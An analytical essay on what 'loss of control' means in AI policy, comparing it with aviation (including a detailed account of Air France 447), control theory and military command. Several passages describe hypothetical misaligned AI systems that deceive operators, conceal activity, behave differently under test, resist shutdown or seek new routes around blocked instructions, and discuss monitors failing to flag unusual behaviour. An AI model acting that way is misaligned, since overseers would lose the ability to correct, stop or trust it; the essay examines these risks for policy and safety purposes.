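# Engineering and military meanings of "control" behind the phrase "loss of control" in AI risk

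## "Loss of control" in AI policy and in older fields

In AI policy, "loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Lawmakers took up the phrase in 2025. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, note in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced models must report. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the US Department of Energy assess how likely such scenarios are, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists loss of control as a systemic risk.

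None of these drafters coined the phrase. Aviation investigators use "loss of control in flight" for a significant, unintended departure from controlled flight, such as an airliner stalling. Stix and colleagues compared usage across industries and found that in American defence documents the phrase can mean that an adversary has gained control of a nuclear weapon. In AI policy, it covers a system that does not do as its operators tell it. An official who has spent a career around aircraft or weapons might well find the phrase familiar. It is hard to establish whether that familiarity made security agencies readier to take the AI risk seriously or whether they would have done so anyway.

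### Misalignment

Most accounts of the AI risk begin with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a simple example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was in the same location in every training level. When they tested the agent in levels where they had moved the coin, it ignored the coin and went to the old location.

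The agent still navigated the new levels competently, but it reached the wrong target. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the place where the coin always is" had produced identical behaviour and earned identical rewards, so the researchers could not tell from the training results which goal the agent had learned. Specialists call this failure goal misgeneralisation. Misalignment can also come from goal misspecification, where the developer's stated goal is a poor stand-in for what the developer wants.

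The researchers never lost control of the coin agent, because they could still stop, retrain or delete it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three further conditions for misalignment to lead to loss of control: the system must have capabilities that could undermine human oversight, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do harm. Such a system might give false information, conceal what it was doing or resist shutdown, because each of these would let it keep pursuing its goal. Somebody could also build or instruct a system to escape control on purpose, and Stix and colleagues add malfunctions that involve no misaligned goal. The report still treats misalignment as the more common concern, and misalignment also seems the least like anything an aircraft or a warhead does.

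### Two official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems have escaped everyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The second definition comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's chapter on safety and security, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute republishes online as *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four systemic risks. One is loss of control, defined as the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

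For a comparison with older fields, the most important difference between the two definitions is whether people can regain control. The panel's definition requires that they cannot, or can only at extreme cost. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), set a slightly weaker condition, "no clear path to regaining control". The Code's definition has no such condition. Elsewhere, the chapter mentions harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, but only as one of six characteristics that may contribute to a systemic risk, not as an essential one.

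Suppose an agent ignores every instruction to stop for three hours, until engineers cut the power to its servers. This is loss of control under the Code's wording, because people lost the ability to shut down a model reliably. It is not under the panel's wording, because the engineers regained control quickly and easily.

There is a decent case for the narrow version, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts to confine emergency planning to catastrophic cases. The paper then distinguishes "extremely costly" from "impossible", since responders can still act in the first situation but perhaps not in the second. The wide version catches failures while they are small, but it groups them with catastrophes. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained that the term was "poorly defined to date" and covered a very wide spectrum. That study adds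 that a chatbot which gets round one of its own guardrails is technically a loss of control event. If officials receive the same warning for that as for human extinction, they may start to ignore it, a danger that Stix and colleagues describe as crying wolf.

Both definitions leave "control" undefined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that writers on the subject discuss how people might lose control, and what would follow, but don't define control. Engineers and military officers in older fields had to define it because they had to design equipment and write orders around it.

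### The idea of control within AI research

The history of AI research is enough to explain the phrase's use in AI policy, so AI policy need not have borrowed it from those older fields.

Alan Turing raised the prospect of machines taking control in a piece published after his death. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that he cited Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel whose characters fear the evolution of machines. Control in this sense resembles control of a country, which one party holds and another might take.

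I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave this idea its lasting form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This condition is odd from an engineering perspective, because a pilot does not rely on an aeroplane's goodwill to learn how to fly it. People would have to rely on the ultraintelligent machine's goodwill because Good assumes it understands the problem better than they do.

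The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this a research topic in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it "the control problem". He asked how the people behind a project could ensure that a superintelligent system they had created would serve their interests. He modeled this on the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal hires an agent who may serve his own interests instead. Bostrom divided the possible solutions into methods that limit what the system can do, such as confining it or setting tripwires that shut it down, and methods that shape its goals. His "control" thus included what most researchers would now call alignment, which people can easily miss if they read the later policy literature with the narrower meaning in mind.

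Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, put the phrase "the problem of control" in the subtitle of *Human Compatible* (2019). His argument concerns the usual way of building AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. If the objective is wrong and the machine is capable enough, it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even without malice or a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Russell proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to accept correction. *Signals in the Noise* reads him as treating loss of control as a threshold, where a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not. That reading is closer to the panel's definition than to the Code's.

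A line of writers from Turing to Russell treats control as a relation between people and an agent that may be cleverer than they are. Their argument does not depend on examples from aviation or nuclear weapons. Official documents that give any history tend to acknowledge this line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names Turing and Good as early voices, together with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician of feedback, who published his own warning in 1960. When the House of Lords Library briefed peers for a debate on controllable AI in January 2026, it traced the concern to the early days of computer science and cited Turing's essay.

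Even analysts who argue from engineering show the same pattern. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, compares the AI risk to accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices and calls it "an established engineering challenge". Its footnotes cite AI literature, including Bostrom, for the meaning of the term, and cite the engineering text, Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, only for the comparison with accidents. In that paper at least, the concept came from AI research and the comparison with engineering was there to persuade. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies Leveson's methods of accident analysis to AI, also presents the safety-critical engineering view as separate from those of AI safety practitioners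 and of writers on existential risk.

The rival account has two weak points. First, Good, Bostrom and Russell supply the word "control" but not the set phrase "loss of control", which was already a term of art in aviation. That may mean little, since people lose control of cars, tempers and companies, and anyone might arrive at the phrase independently. More seriously, the origin of a phrase does not settle how an audience understood it. A researcher may write "loss of control" with Bostrom in mind, and a former air force officer may read it with a spinning aircraft in mind. The descent within AI research is therefore strong evidence against the claim that engineers or soldiers supplied the idea, but weak evidence against the claim that their vocabulary helped it spread.

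### Four older meanings

In aviation, loss of control in flight is an accident category that typically involves a crew trying to fly an aircraft that has left its flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads it was designed for. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system by feedback, which means measuring what the system does and using the measurement to choose the next input. Control is lost once the system leaves the recoverable set, the states from which some permitted input can still bring it back to safety. Nuclear weapons policy requires both positive control, the assurance that crews will use the weapons when properly ordered, and negative control, the assurance that nobody will ever use them without a proper order. In the military, command and control is the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over assigned forces, and a commander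 loses it when orders stop arriving or subordinates stop obeying.

| Field | Who controls | What they control | What losing control means | Does the controlled thing have aims of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The flight crew, with automatic systems | An aircraft | The aircraft departs from controlled flight | No |
| Control theory | Whoever, or whatever device, chooses the inputs | Any system with measurable behaviour | No permitted input can return the system to safety | No |
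| Nuclear weapons policy | Political leaders and the military chain beneath them | Weapons, and the people who handle them | Somebody uses a weapon without a proper order, or nobody can use it when ordered | The weapons no, the people yes |
| Military command | A designated commander | Assigned forces | Orders do not arrive, or the forces do not follow them | Yes: they are people |
| AI policy, for comparison | Developers, deployers and users | A general-purpose AI system | People can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the system | In effect, if it is misaligned |

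In the last column, a system has "aims" if its behaviour keeps tending towards some result despite obstacles, including human correction. This does not require an inner life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines capabilities such as deception only by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and makes no assumption about consciousness.

The comparison is weakest in that column. An airspeed sensor can fail and mislead a crew, but its failures do not depend on whether an inspector is watching. A misaligned AI system might behave well under test and badly afterwards, and an official would not learn to expect that from the first two rows. The rows on weapons and command do include agents who can hide their intentions, but those agents are people, and a state can vet them, pay them, court-martial them and appeal to their loyalty.

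The older meanings also differ on whether lost control can be regained, much as the two official definitions do. A crew that recovers from a stall still lost control of the aircraft for some seconds, and the Code's wording would likewise count an AI system that engineers brought back under control. By definition, a system cannot recover from a state outside the recoverable set, which is close to the panel's definition of loss of control.

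### Testing whether the older meanings helped

If a defence ministry paid no attention to misalignment in 2020 but had a team working on it in 2025, the vocabulary of "loss of control" would be only one possible explanation. Four tests help to distinguish it from the others.

1. Officials cite the older meanings. A general who justifies work on AI by pointing to aircraft accidents or the custody of warheads leaves direct evidence of the link. Silence proves less, because people seldom explain the associations of a word they have used for thirty years. A citation can also mislead, if a speechwriter added the comparison after the decision.

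2. Interest follows a change of wording. Money, staff or warnings should appear after the risk reaches an agency as "loss of control", and not while its advocates were still calling it something else. An agency that acted first and adopted the phrase later fails the test outright. Passing it shows only the right order of events.

3. The phrase succeeds where another name failed. The ideal case would be one audience that heard about the same risk twice, shrugged at "misalignment" or "existential risk", and acted on "loss of control". This comes closest to an experiment and would be the most persuasive finding of the four. Records of it are likely to be scarce, since few people write up the briefing that went nowhere.

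4. Other causes do not explain the timing. The strongest competitor is progress in AI itself: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the revival of concern about loss of control to recent improvements in capabilities. Alarming laboratory results, real incidents, international summits and the persistence of a few well-placed researchers could each have moved an agency too. If officials acted within weeks of such an event, and would plausibly have done so whatever anyone called the risk, the wording has little left to explain.

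## Loss of control in flight and the crash of Air France 447

In 2000 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which brings together American regulators, airlines and manufacturers, defined loss of control as a significant, unintended departure of an aeroplane from controlled flight, from its operational envelope or from usual flight attitudes (the angles of its nose and wings to the horizon). *Loss of Control In Flight* (Bromfield and Landry, 2019) compares this definition with three later ones, all of which include a deviation from the intended flight path.

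Slides from Kenya Airways give the definition in almost the same words and add its exclusions. A "significant" departure implies an accident or incident, and an accident in which the crew kept control does not count. For example, investigators separately count "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a sound aeroplane into a hillside in cloud. The cause of the departure makes no difference. A cargo jet crashed at Louisville in November 2025 after its left engine and pylon broke away just after lift-off. SKYbrary, an online safety reference, files the crash under loss of control in its *Accident and Serious Incident Reports* (2025), along with accidents that began with a pilot's mistake.

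The wording leaves room for argument about how large a departure must be and when it began. James Wilborn and John Foster tried to settle such arguments with flight data in *Defining Commercial Transport Loss of Control* (2004). They drew five envelopes, each a chart of two quantities with a boundary around the normal values.

| Envelope | The two quantities |
|---|---|
| Adverse aerodynamics | Angle of attack (between the wing and the oncoming air) and sideslip |
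| Unusual attitude | Pitch of the nose and bank of the wings |
| Structural integrity | Airspeed and the load on the airframe |
| Dynamic pitch control | Where the nose is heading and how far the pilot is pushing or pulling |
| Dynamic roll control | Where the wings are heading and how far the pilot is commanding a roll |

Pairing the quantities reveals dangers that neither would reveal alone. For example, pulling back on the controls is sensible when the nose is dropping but reckless when it is already high. In Bromfield and Landry's summary of the test, an aircraft has lost control if it leaves three or more envelopes. The high threshold makes sense because a gust can briefly push a well-flown aircraft out of one envelope.

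Bromfield and Landry object that the test uses only outputs. It can confirm from recorded data that an aircraft departed from controlled flight, but it gives little guidance on how to prevent the next departure. A crew needs to act before the aircraft exceeds a third envelope, and may have well under a minute to do so. Belcastro's NASA briefing *Aircraft Loss of Control* (2015), which draws on Wilborn and Foster, lists several signs, any one of which is enough to count as loss of control. One is that the pilot can no longer predict how the aircraft will respond to the controls. This is the aviation wording closest to the EU Code's, which is about whether people can "reliably" direct a model.

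### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 carrying 216 passengers and 12 crew, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. It hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28 Universal Time the next morning, and everyone on board died. Searchers took almost two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres down. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, then used the flight recorders to reconstruct the flight almost second by second in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

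The captain had left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02. Of the two remaining co-pilots, the one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the other had 6,547. They were cruising at 35,000 feet.

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, a fault that usually clears within a minute or two. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, though the aeroplane had not slowed down. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust, and the pilot flying said he had the controls.

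The flying pilot had also lost the aircraft's protection against stalling. On an A330 the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under the normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the point at which the wing stalls, meaning that the airflow separates from the wing and it loses much of its lift. A pilot can therefore hold the stick fully back without stalling. When the computers detected that the airspeed readings were unreliable, they switched to an "alternate" law that lacks this protection. His colleague read the change aloud from the display, but BEA thinks the flying pilot may not have understood what it meant and may have still believed that the aeroplane could not stall.

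He pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aeroplane climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. At that altitude an airliner can climb so fast only by losing speed. His colleague told him several times to go down, and he lowered the nose somewhat, but the aeroplane was already at about 37,000 feet and still rising. By 2:10:36 it had lost about 50 knots. The left-hand speed display, which had been wrong for 29 seconds, was correct again by then, and the standby instrument recovered about half a minute later.

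At 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The flying pilot selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aeroplane peaked at about 38,000 feet, with its angle of attack at 16 degrees and growing, and then began to fall. When the captain came back at about 2:11:42, it was at roughly 35,000 feet, descending at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still pointing upwards. The situation was harder for him to diagnose because the aeroplane was close to the altitude at which he had left it.

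### The warning that stopped

The stall warning depends on the angle of attack, which small sensors on the fuselage measure. The sensors need enough airflow, so Airbus's logic treated their readings as invalid whenever all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, to prevent false alarms. But in a deep enough stall, the measured airspeeds can also drop that low. This happened just after the captain returned, and the warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds, even though the angle of attack was above 40 degrees.

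Shortly after 2:12 the flying pilot correctly pushed the nose down, which reduced the angle of attack. The measured speeds became valid again, so the stall warning restarted. The warning had been silent during the worst of the stall and sounded when he began to correct it. BEA concludes that these starts and stops added to the captain's confusion.

The co-pilots had other reasons to doubt the warning. It had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected, when they had no reason to expect a stall. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, had disappeared and then reappeared, indicating that the nose should be raised. No instrument showed the angle of attack. The flying pilot also seems to have feared that the aeroplane was going too fast, perhaps because of the noise and shaking, and he said he had the impression they "have speed". He sometimes reduced thrust,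 as if for an overspeed, and at other times applied full thrust, as if for a stall.

At about 2:12, as the aeroplane descended through 31,500 feet, recovery was perhaps still possible, but BEA judged that it would have taken an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation. At 2:13:32 the pilot flying said that they were about to reach 10,000 feet. In the last recorded second the nose was 16 degrees up and the aeroplane was falling at 10,912 feet a minute.

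According to the BEA, the crew lost "cognitive control of the situation" before they lost physical control of the aeroplane. The engines still responded to the thrust levers, and lowering the nose still reduced the angle of attack, but for most of the descent the crew did not correctly understand what they were trying to control.

### How common it is

Two NASA studies give the most detailed counts of loss-of-control accidents. *Aircraft Loss-of-Control Accident Analysis*, by Belcastro and Foster, covers accident reports from 1979 to 2009, mostly on airline flights. Its search was not exhaustive, and it excludes military, private, cargo, charter and corporate flights, as well as Russian aircraft, whose reports had too little detail. For the later *Aircraft Loss of Control*, Belcastro, Newman and colleagues searched eleven sources for 1996 to 2010 and included business jets, small commuter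 aircraft and nonfatal incidents. Boeing's count is narrower, covering only large commercial jets, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *Recovery Program* reports it for 2001 to 2010.

| Study | Period | What it counted | Events | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belcastro and Foster | 1979–2009 | Mostly airline accidents | 126 | 6,087 |
| Belcastro and colleagues | 1996–2010 | Accidents and incidents, wider range of aircraft | 278 | 7,254 on board, 235 on the ground |
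| Boeing, through the Flight Safety Foundation | 2001–2010 | Fatal accidents to large commercial jets | 20 of 87 | 1,756 on board, 231 others |

The samples overlap, so the rows cannot be added. By Boeing's count, loss of control accounted for nearly a quarter of fatal jet accidents in that decade, more than any other category. IATA's *2009–2018 Loss of Control ─ Inflight Accident Analysis Report* (2019), from the airlines' trade association, still ranked it the most significant cause of fatal accidents in commercial aviation.

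Loss of control in flight is nevertheless very rare. Bromfield and Landry cite IATA rates of 0.09 accidents per million flights for commercial jets and 0.68 for turboprops over a five-year period. Turboprops fly lower and slower, and ice and gusts affect them more.

Belcastro and Foster also worked out the order in which things went wrong in their 126 accidents. A system fault came first in 42 and an inappropriate crew response in 18, but such a response contributed at some point in 54. Crews more often mishandled an existing problem, as on Air France 447, than started one. The proportions depend on the sample and on how analysts classify events. In the preliminary figures that Belcastro presented in 2015, inappropriate action or inaction by the crew featured in 160 of 275 events, or 58 per cent.

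### Training crews to recover

Neither co-pilot on Air France 447 had trained for an unexpected stall at cruising altitude. They had practised stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at around 10,000 feet, knowing that the stall warning would come. In cruise, an A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the level that triggers the warning. The BEA found that airline training did not make up for pilots' lack of manual flying at high altitude, and that an exercise with a known script could not startle pilots the way a real failure does.

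The industry's main response is upset prevention and recovery training. An upset, such as an extreme bank or a stall, is an unintended departure from the conditions pilots normally meet in service or training. Crews learn to notice one developing and, if it happens anyway, to recover in a set order. In a stall, the pilot first lowers the nose to reduce the angle of attack, accepting a loss of height, and only then levels the wings and adjusts the thrust. Older drills put more weight on adding thrust and keeping height, which can work near the ground, where the engines have power to spare. BEA suspects that the flying pilot was remembering such a drill when he chose full thrust and a nose-up attitude of about 12 degrees.

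The International Civil Aviation Organization published a manual on upset recovery training in 2014. A 2013 US rule gave airlines until 2019 to train their pilots in simulators for full stalls and upset recovery. European regulators now require new commercial pilots to practise upsets in a real aeroplane. Simulators also had to improve, because most modelled flight beyond the stall poorly.

Progress was slow before these rules took effect. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a presentation by a CAST team co-chaired by Wilborn described only "a little bit of progress" on loss of control. Over the previous two decades, the industry had halved accidents in which crews flew into terrain, an improvement credited in large part to better technology and training. A terrain warning device addresses one hazard, but loss of control can start with ice, a failed sensor, a gust or a confused pilot.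 Belcastro and Foster concluded that no single intervention would prevent it.

Training also has limits. Bromfield and Landry list five conditions for recovery. The crew must recognise the situation, understand the state of the aircraft and its automation, and apply the right method, and training can help with these three. The crew must also have enough height and enough control authority to carry out the recovery. The crew at Louisville, who lost an engine just after take-off, had almost no height.

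### What carries over to AI

The crash of Air France 447 illustrates a risk of automation that handles routine work and leaves the rest to a person. Belcastro and Jacobson observe in *Future Integrated Systems Concept for Preventing Aircraft Loss-of-Control Accidents* that aircraft control systems often disengage and return authority to the pilot in abnormal conditions. The person therefore takes over when the work is hardest, with little recent practice. Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its computer network for a year, until the agent halts on an error it cannot handle. The engineers who take over may not have configured the network by hand in months, and they will have to work out what the agent did before they can fix the problem.

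The stall warning's designers had a sound reason to make it discard readings taken at very low speed, but this meant that it went silent in the most extreme stall. Software that monitors an AI system could fail in the same way if it treated sufficiently strange behaviour as bad data. Its operators would then take the lack of an alarm as a sign that the system was behaving normally. Designers of such software should ask what it will report in conditions far outside those they expect.

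These parallels concern people who misunderstand a machine, and they would hold even for AI systems without misaligned goals. They fit less well with the fear behind most AI policy on loss of control. On Air France 447, the automation returned control to the pilots within seconds of the fault, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about a system that would not give up control.

An aircraft does not resist recovery. During the stall, the A330's adjustable tailplane moved to a steep nose-up setting and stayed there because it was following the pilot's own nose-up commands. The stall warning came back when the pilot lowered the nose because it followed a fixed rule about airspeed. Once engineers knew the rule, they could change it or teach pilots about it, and the aircraft would not respond by finding another way to stay stalled. Recovery training depends on the same technique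 working the next time the same stall occurs. A misaligned AI system, by contrast, might look for a second way around its operators' instructions if they blocked the first.

Engineers also know where most of an aircraft's limits lie. They can calculate the angle at which a wing will stall, then check the answer in a wind tunnel and in test flights. They know less about flight outside the normal envelope, and NASA has flown a 5.5 per cent scale model of an airliner into stalls to collect data that would be too dangerous to gather with a crew on board. Even so, engineers know roughly where the uncertain region begins. AI developers can test a model on many tasks, but they have no equivalent of aerodynamics for predicting how far from those tasks it will still behave well.

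Aviation analysts have hundreds of cases to study, so they can estimate how often loss of control happens, see which faults tend to come first and judge whether a new rule has helped. For AI, no publicly known event seems to meet the panel's definition of loss of control, so nobody can calculate a rate. Analysts could calculate one under the Code's wider definition, but a thousand cases of chatbots briefly ignoring their instructions would be little help in estimating the odds of an AI system that nobody could stop.

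Aviation sources disagree about whether loss of control must be permanent. IATA reserves the category for accidents with an "unrecoverable deviation" from the intended flight path, which resembles the panel's approach. CAST's definition has no such condition, and Belcastro and colleagues state that loss of control need not be unrecoverable, though it may become so if nobody deals with it. Bromfield and Landry want the definition to include recoveries because crews who survive can explain what worked. The NASA data illustrate their point. Of eight events with blocked airspeed or pressure sensors, five, including Air France 447, killed a total of 567 people, and three killed nobody. One of those three happened over Ghana about four months before the Air France 447 crash.

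This is a good argument for recording AI failures that people manage to correct, whatever policymakers call them. It also means that an official with an aviation background might not take "loss of control" to mean something final. Such an official would probably think of a dangerous few minutes in which a well-trained crew could still save the aircraft, and might ask for better instruments and more practice.

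## Control theory and the limits of recovery

The five flight envelopes can show that a crew lost control, but only after the aircraft has crossed their boundaries. Engineers can use control theory earlier, to work out from a system's current state and the available inputs whether it can still be recovered. The theory works for anything they can describe with equations, such as an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a heated room. Much of the difficulty in extending it to AI comes from the need for such a description.

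### The feedback loop

A heating system with a thermostat has all the parts of a feedback control system. A sensor measures the temperature of the room, a controller compares the reading with the temperature the owner wants, and an actuator, the boiler, adds heat if the room is too cold. The room is the controlled system. The sensor then measures the room again, and this feedback lets the controller adjust for the effect of its previous action. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it gives the same heat on a mild day as in a blizzard.

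A system is stable if it returns to its target after a small disturbance, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl, and unstable if it moves further away, like a marble on top of an upturned bowl. Feedback can hold an unstable system in place, which is how people balance a broom on one hand. Late feedback can also destabilize a stable system. For example, someone in a shower with slow pipes turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, and turns it further, so the water becomes scalding.

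### Controllability

However well a controller acts, it may be unable to bring a system from some states to its target. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman called a state controllable if some input can take the system from that state to its target in a finite time. A system is completely controllable if every state is controllable. By "state" he meant the smallest set of numbers one must know now to predict what the system will do next, such as the position and speed of a car on a straight road.

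The car is controllable. The pedals act directly only on speed, but speed changes position, so a driver who can also reverse can bring the car to rest anywhere on the road. One of Kalman's examples is not controllable. It amounts to two identical rooms whose heaters share a single dial. The dial changes the average temperature but cannot affect the difference between the rooms.

Kalman's rank condition tests for this by arithmetic. It applies to linear systems, in which doubling an input doubles its effect, and which engineers write as

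x' = Fx + du

Here x is the list of n numbers that make up the state, and x' is their rate of change. F describes how the state changes by itself, u is the input, and d describes which parts of the state the input pushes directly. Multiplying d by F gives the direction in which the system's own behaviour carries that push next. The system is completely controllable exactly when the n vectors d, Fd, ..., Fⁿ⁻¹d are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others.

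For the car, d is (0, 1), because the pedals change speed, not position, and Fd is (1, 0), because speed changes position. These vectors lie on different lines, so the car passes the test. For the two rooms, d is (1, 1) and Fd is (−1, −1) in suitable units, and the rooms fail because both vectors lie on the same line.

Kalman's matching test for sensors, called observability, is whether measurements taken over some period are enough to work out the system's state. In a system that fails this test, some of the behaviour never shows up in the available measurements (Gilbert, 1963). Good controls are little help to an operator who cannot tell what state the system is in. The crew of Air France 447 had working controls, but no instrument showed them the angle of attack.

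### Limited strength and delay

The rank condition takes no account of how strong the input is. Kalman notes that with unlimited input, a controller could return a completely controllable system to its target in as short a time as anyone liked. Real engines and rudders have limits. Once he capped the input, the states from which an unstable system could return shrank to a bounded region. This region is the recoverable set, and an example with a single number shows how it arises:

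x' = 0.5x + u, where u must lie between −1 and 1

Let x be the system's distance from its target, x = 0. The term 0.5x pushes the system away from the target, more strongly the further away it is. The system passes Kalman's controllability test because the input acts directly on x, its only state variable.

At x = 1 the system pushes outwards at 0.5 per second. The controller can push back at 1, so x falls. At x = 2 the outward push is also 1, and the controller can only hold x where it is. At x = 2.1 the outward push is 1.05, so x grows faster and faster whatever the controller does. The same holds on the negative side, so the system is recoverable only while x is between −2 and 2.

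Little would look wrong at the boundary. With the controller pushing back as hard as it can, a system that starts at 1.9 returns to zero in about six seconds, while one that starts at 2.1 reaches 4 in about the same time. After the first second they are at about 1.84 and 2.16, and an onlooker might not guess that only one of them will return to zero. An official trained in this theory might therefore readily accept that people could permanently lose control of an AI system some time before it did any visible harm.

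Now suppose the controller does nothing for two seconds. In t seconds x grows by a factor of e^(0.5t), so in two seconds it grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. To be below 2 when the controller starts acting, x must have started below 2/e, or about 0.74. If x started at 1, a controller that acted immediately would have corrected it in 1.4 seconds, but after the two-second delay x is too large to recover.

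| Seconds before the controller acts | Start must be below (input up to 1) | Start must be below (input up to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.027 |

Doubling the controller's strength doubles the limit. Each second of delay cuts the limit by about 39 per cent, so doubling the strength makes up for only 1.4 seconds of delay.

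The controller in this example knows the equation, measures x exactly and always picks the best available input, but it still fails if it is too weak or acts too late. Engineers at an AI company could likewise diagnose a runaway agent correctly but have no way to stop it fast enough. The example's numbers do not apply to AI systems, since nobody has shown that an AI system's departures from its instructions grow at a steady exponential rate.

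### Defining loss of control for an aircraft

In 2009 a NASA-funded team applied this mathematics to aircraft. In *Aircraft Accident Prevention*, Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues complained that loss of control was "not well-defined" for rigorous analysis, and that pilots may differ on what they report as a loss of control. They wanted a definition that, unlike the flight envelopes, would show how ice or a jammed control surface makes an aircraft more likely to go out of control.

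The team used equations for NASA's Generic Transport Model, a 5.5 per cent scale airliner. They first calculated how close the aircraft came to failing Kalman's test as it slowed down in a gentle climb. Their measure, which is zero when the aircraft fails the test, was 0.0019 at 83.78 feet per second, had roughly halved by 83.39, and reached zero at 83.26, the stall point. The pilot's influence over the aircraft therefore starts to fade before the stall.

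They also found that a controller designed for one side of the stall point will fail on the other. Pilots can have the same problem. Pulling back on the stick normally makes an aeroplane climb, but on Air France 447 it kept the aeroplane stalled.

In another simulation, the team put the model into a turn at three speeds and left the controls alone. At 90 feet per second, it settled into the turn. At 87, it began to swing violently from side to side within 20 seconds as it slowly descended. At 85, about the stall speed, it fell steeply in a motion that looked chaotic.

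To define loss of control, they started from limits the aircraft should stay within. In their example, its speed had to stay between 90 and 240 feet per second and its path within 22 degrees of level. They then computed the safe set, the states from which some permitted combination of thrust and elevator can keep the aircraft within those limits. The safe set left out some states that were within the limits. An aircraft flying slowly and already descending steeply was within every limit, but its wings could not produce enough lift to stop the descent from steepening. Even full thrust and full elevator could not keep it within the limits, "no matter how clever the pilot".

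The researchers say that leaving the safe set is, strictly speaking, loss of control, though an aircraft may be "out of control and yet recoverable". In one test, they stalled a small model aircraft in a turn, waited ten seconds and reset the controls to their values for stable flight. The model recovered after dropping about 1,400 feet. Distances grow in proportion to the aircraft's size, so a full-size airliner would drop about 25,000 feet in the same manoeuvre.

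The safe set and the recoverable set are easy to confuse in AI policy. Suppose engineers notice that an agent is about to publish confidential files. They are outside the safe set because no available action can prevent the breach, but inside the recoverable set because they can shut the agent down a minute later. The International AI Safety Report's definition would not count this as loss of control.

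The results come from simulations of one undamaged aircraft, and the safe-set example reduces its motion to two numbers, speed and the angle of its path. Even so, the team could state the limits, list the inputs and calculate the boundary, which no one has done for a general-purpose AI system.

### Ashby's law and Wiener's warning

A controller also needs enough different responses. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made this point in 1956 in his law of requisite variety. Suppose a system faces twelve kinds of disturbance, its controller has three responses, and no response produces the same outcome for two different kinds of disturbance. Each outcome can then result from at most three kinds of disturbance, so the controller cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. If only one outcome is acceptable, the controller needs twelve responses.

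*Reframing AI Loss of Control* distinguishes the variety a system has from the variety it uses. A boiler may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but that does not help if somebody has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, a company may have an off switch but refuse to use it because its customers depend on the AI system.

Ashby was working in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that learning machines could escape their makers' control. He rejected the common view that people can always interfere with a machine because they built it. Programs that learned to play draughts could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and he wrote that these programs had escaped their makers' fully effective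 control.

Part of Wiener's argument is about delay. A machine may be open to human criticism in theory, but if it works much faster than people do, the criticism comes too late to matter. Wiener compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. He added that the power to stop a machine is not enough, because people also need the information to know when to use it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his body. Ataxia can be as disabling as paralysis. In Kalman's terms, the patient has controllability but lacks observability.

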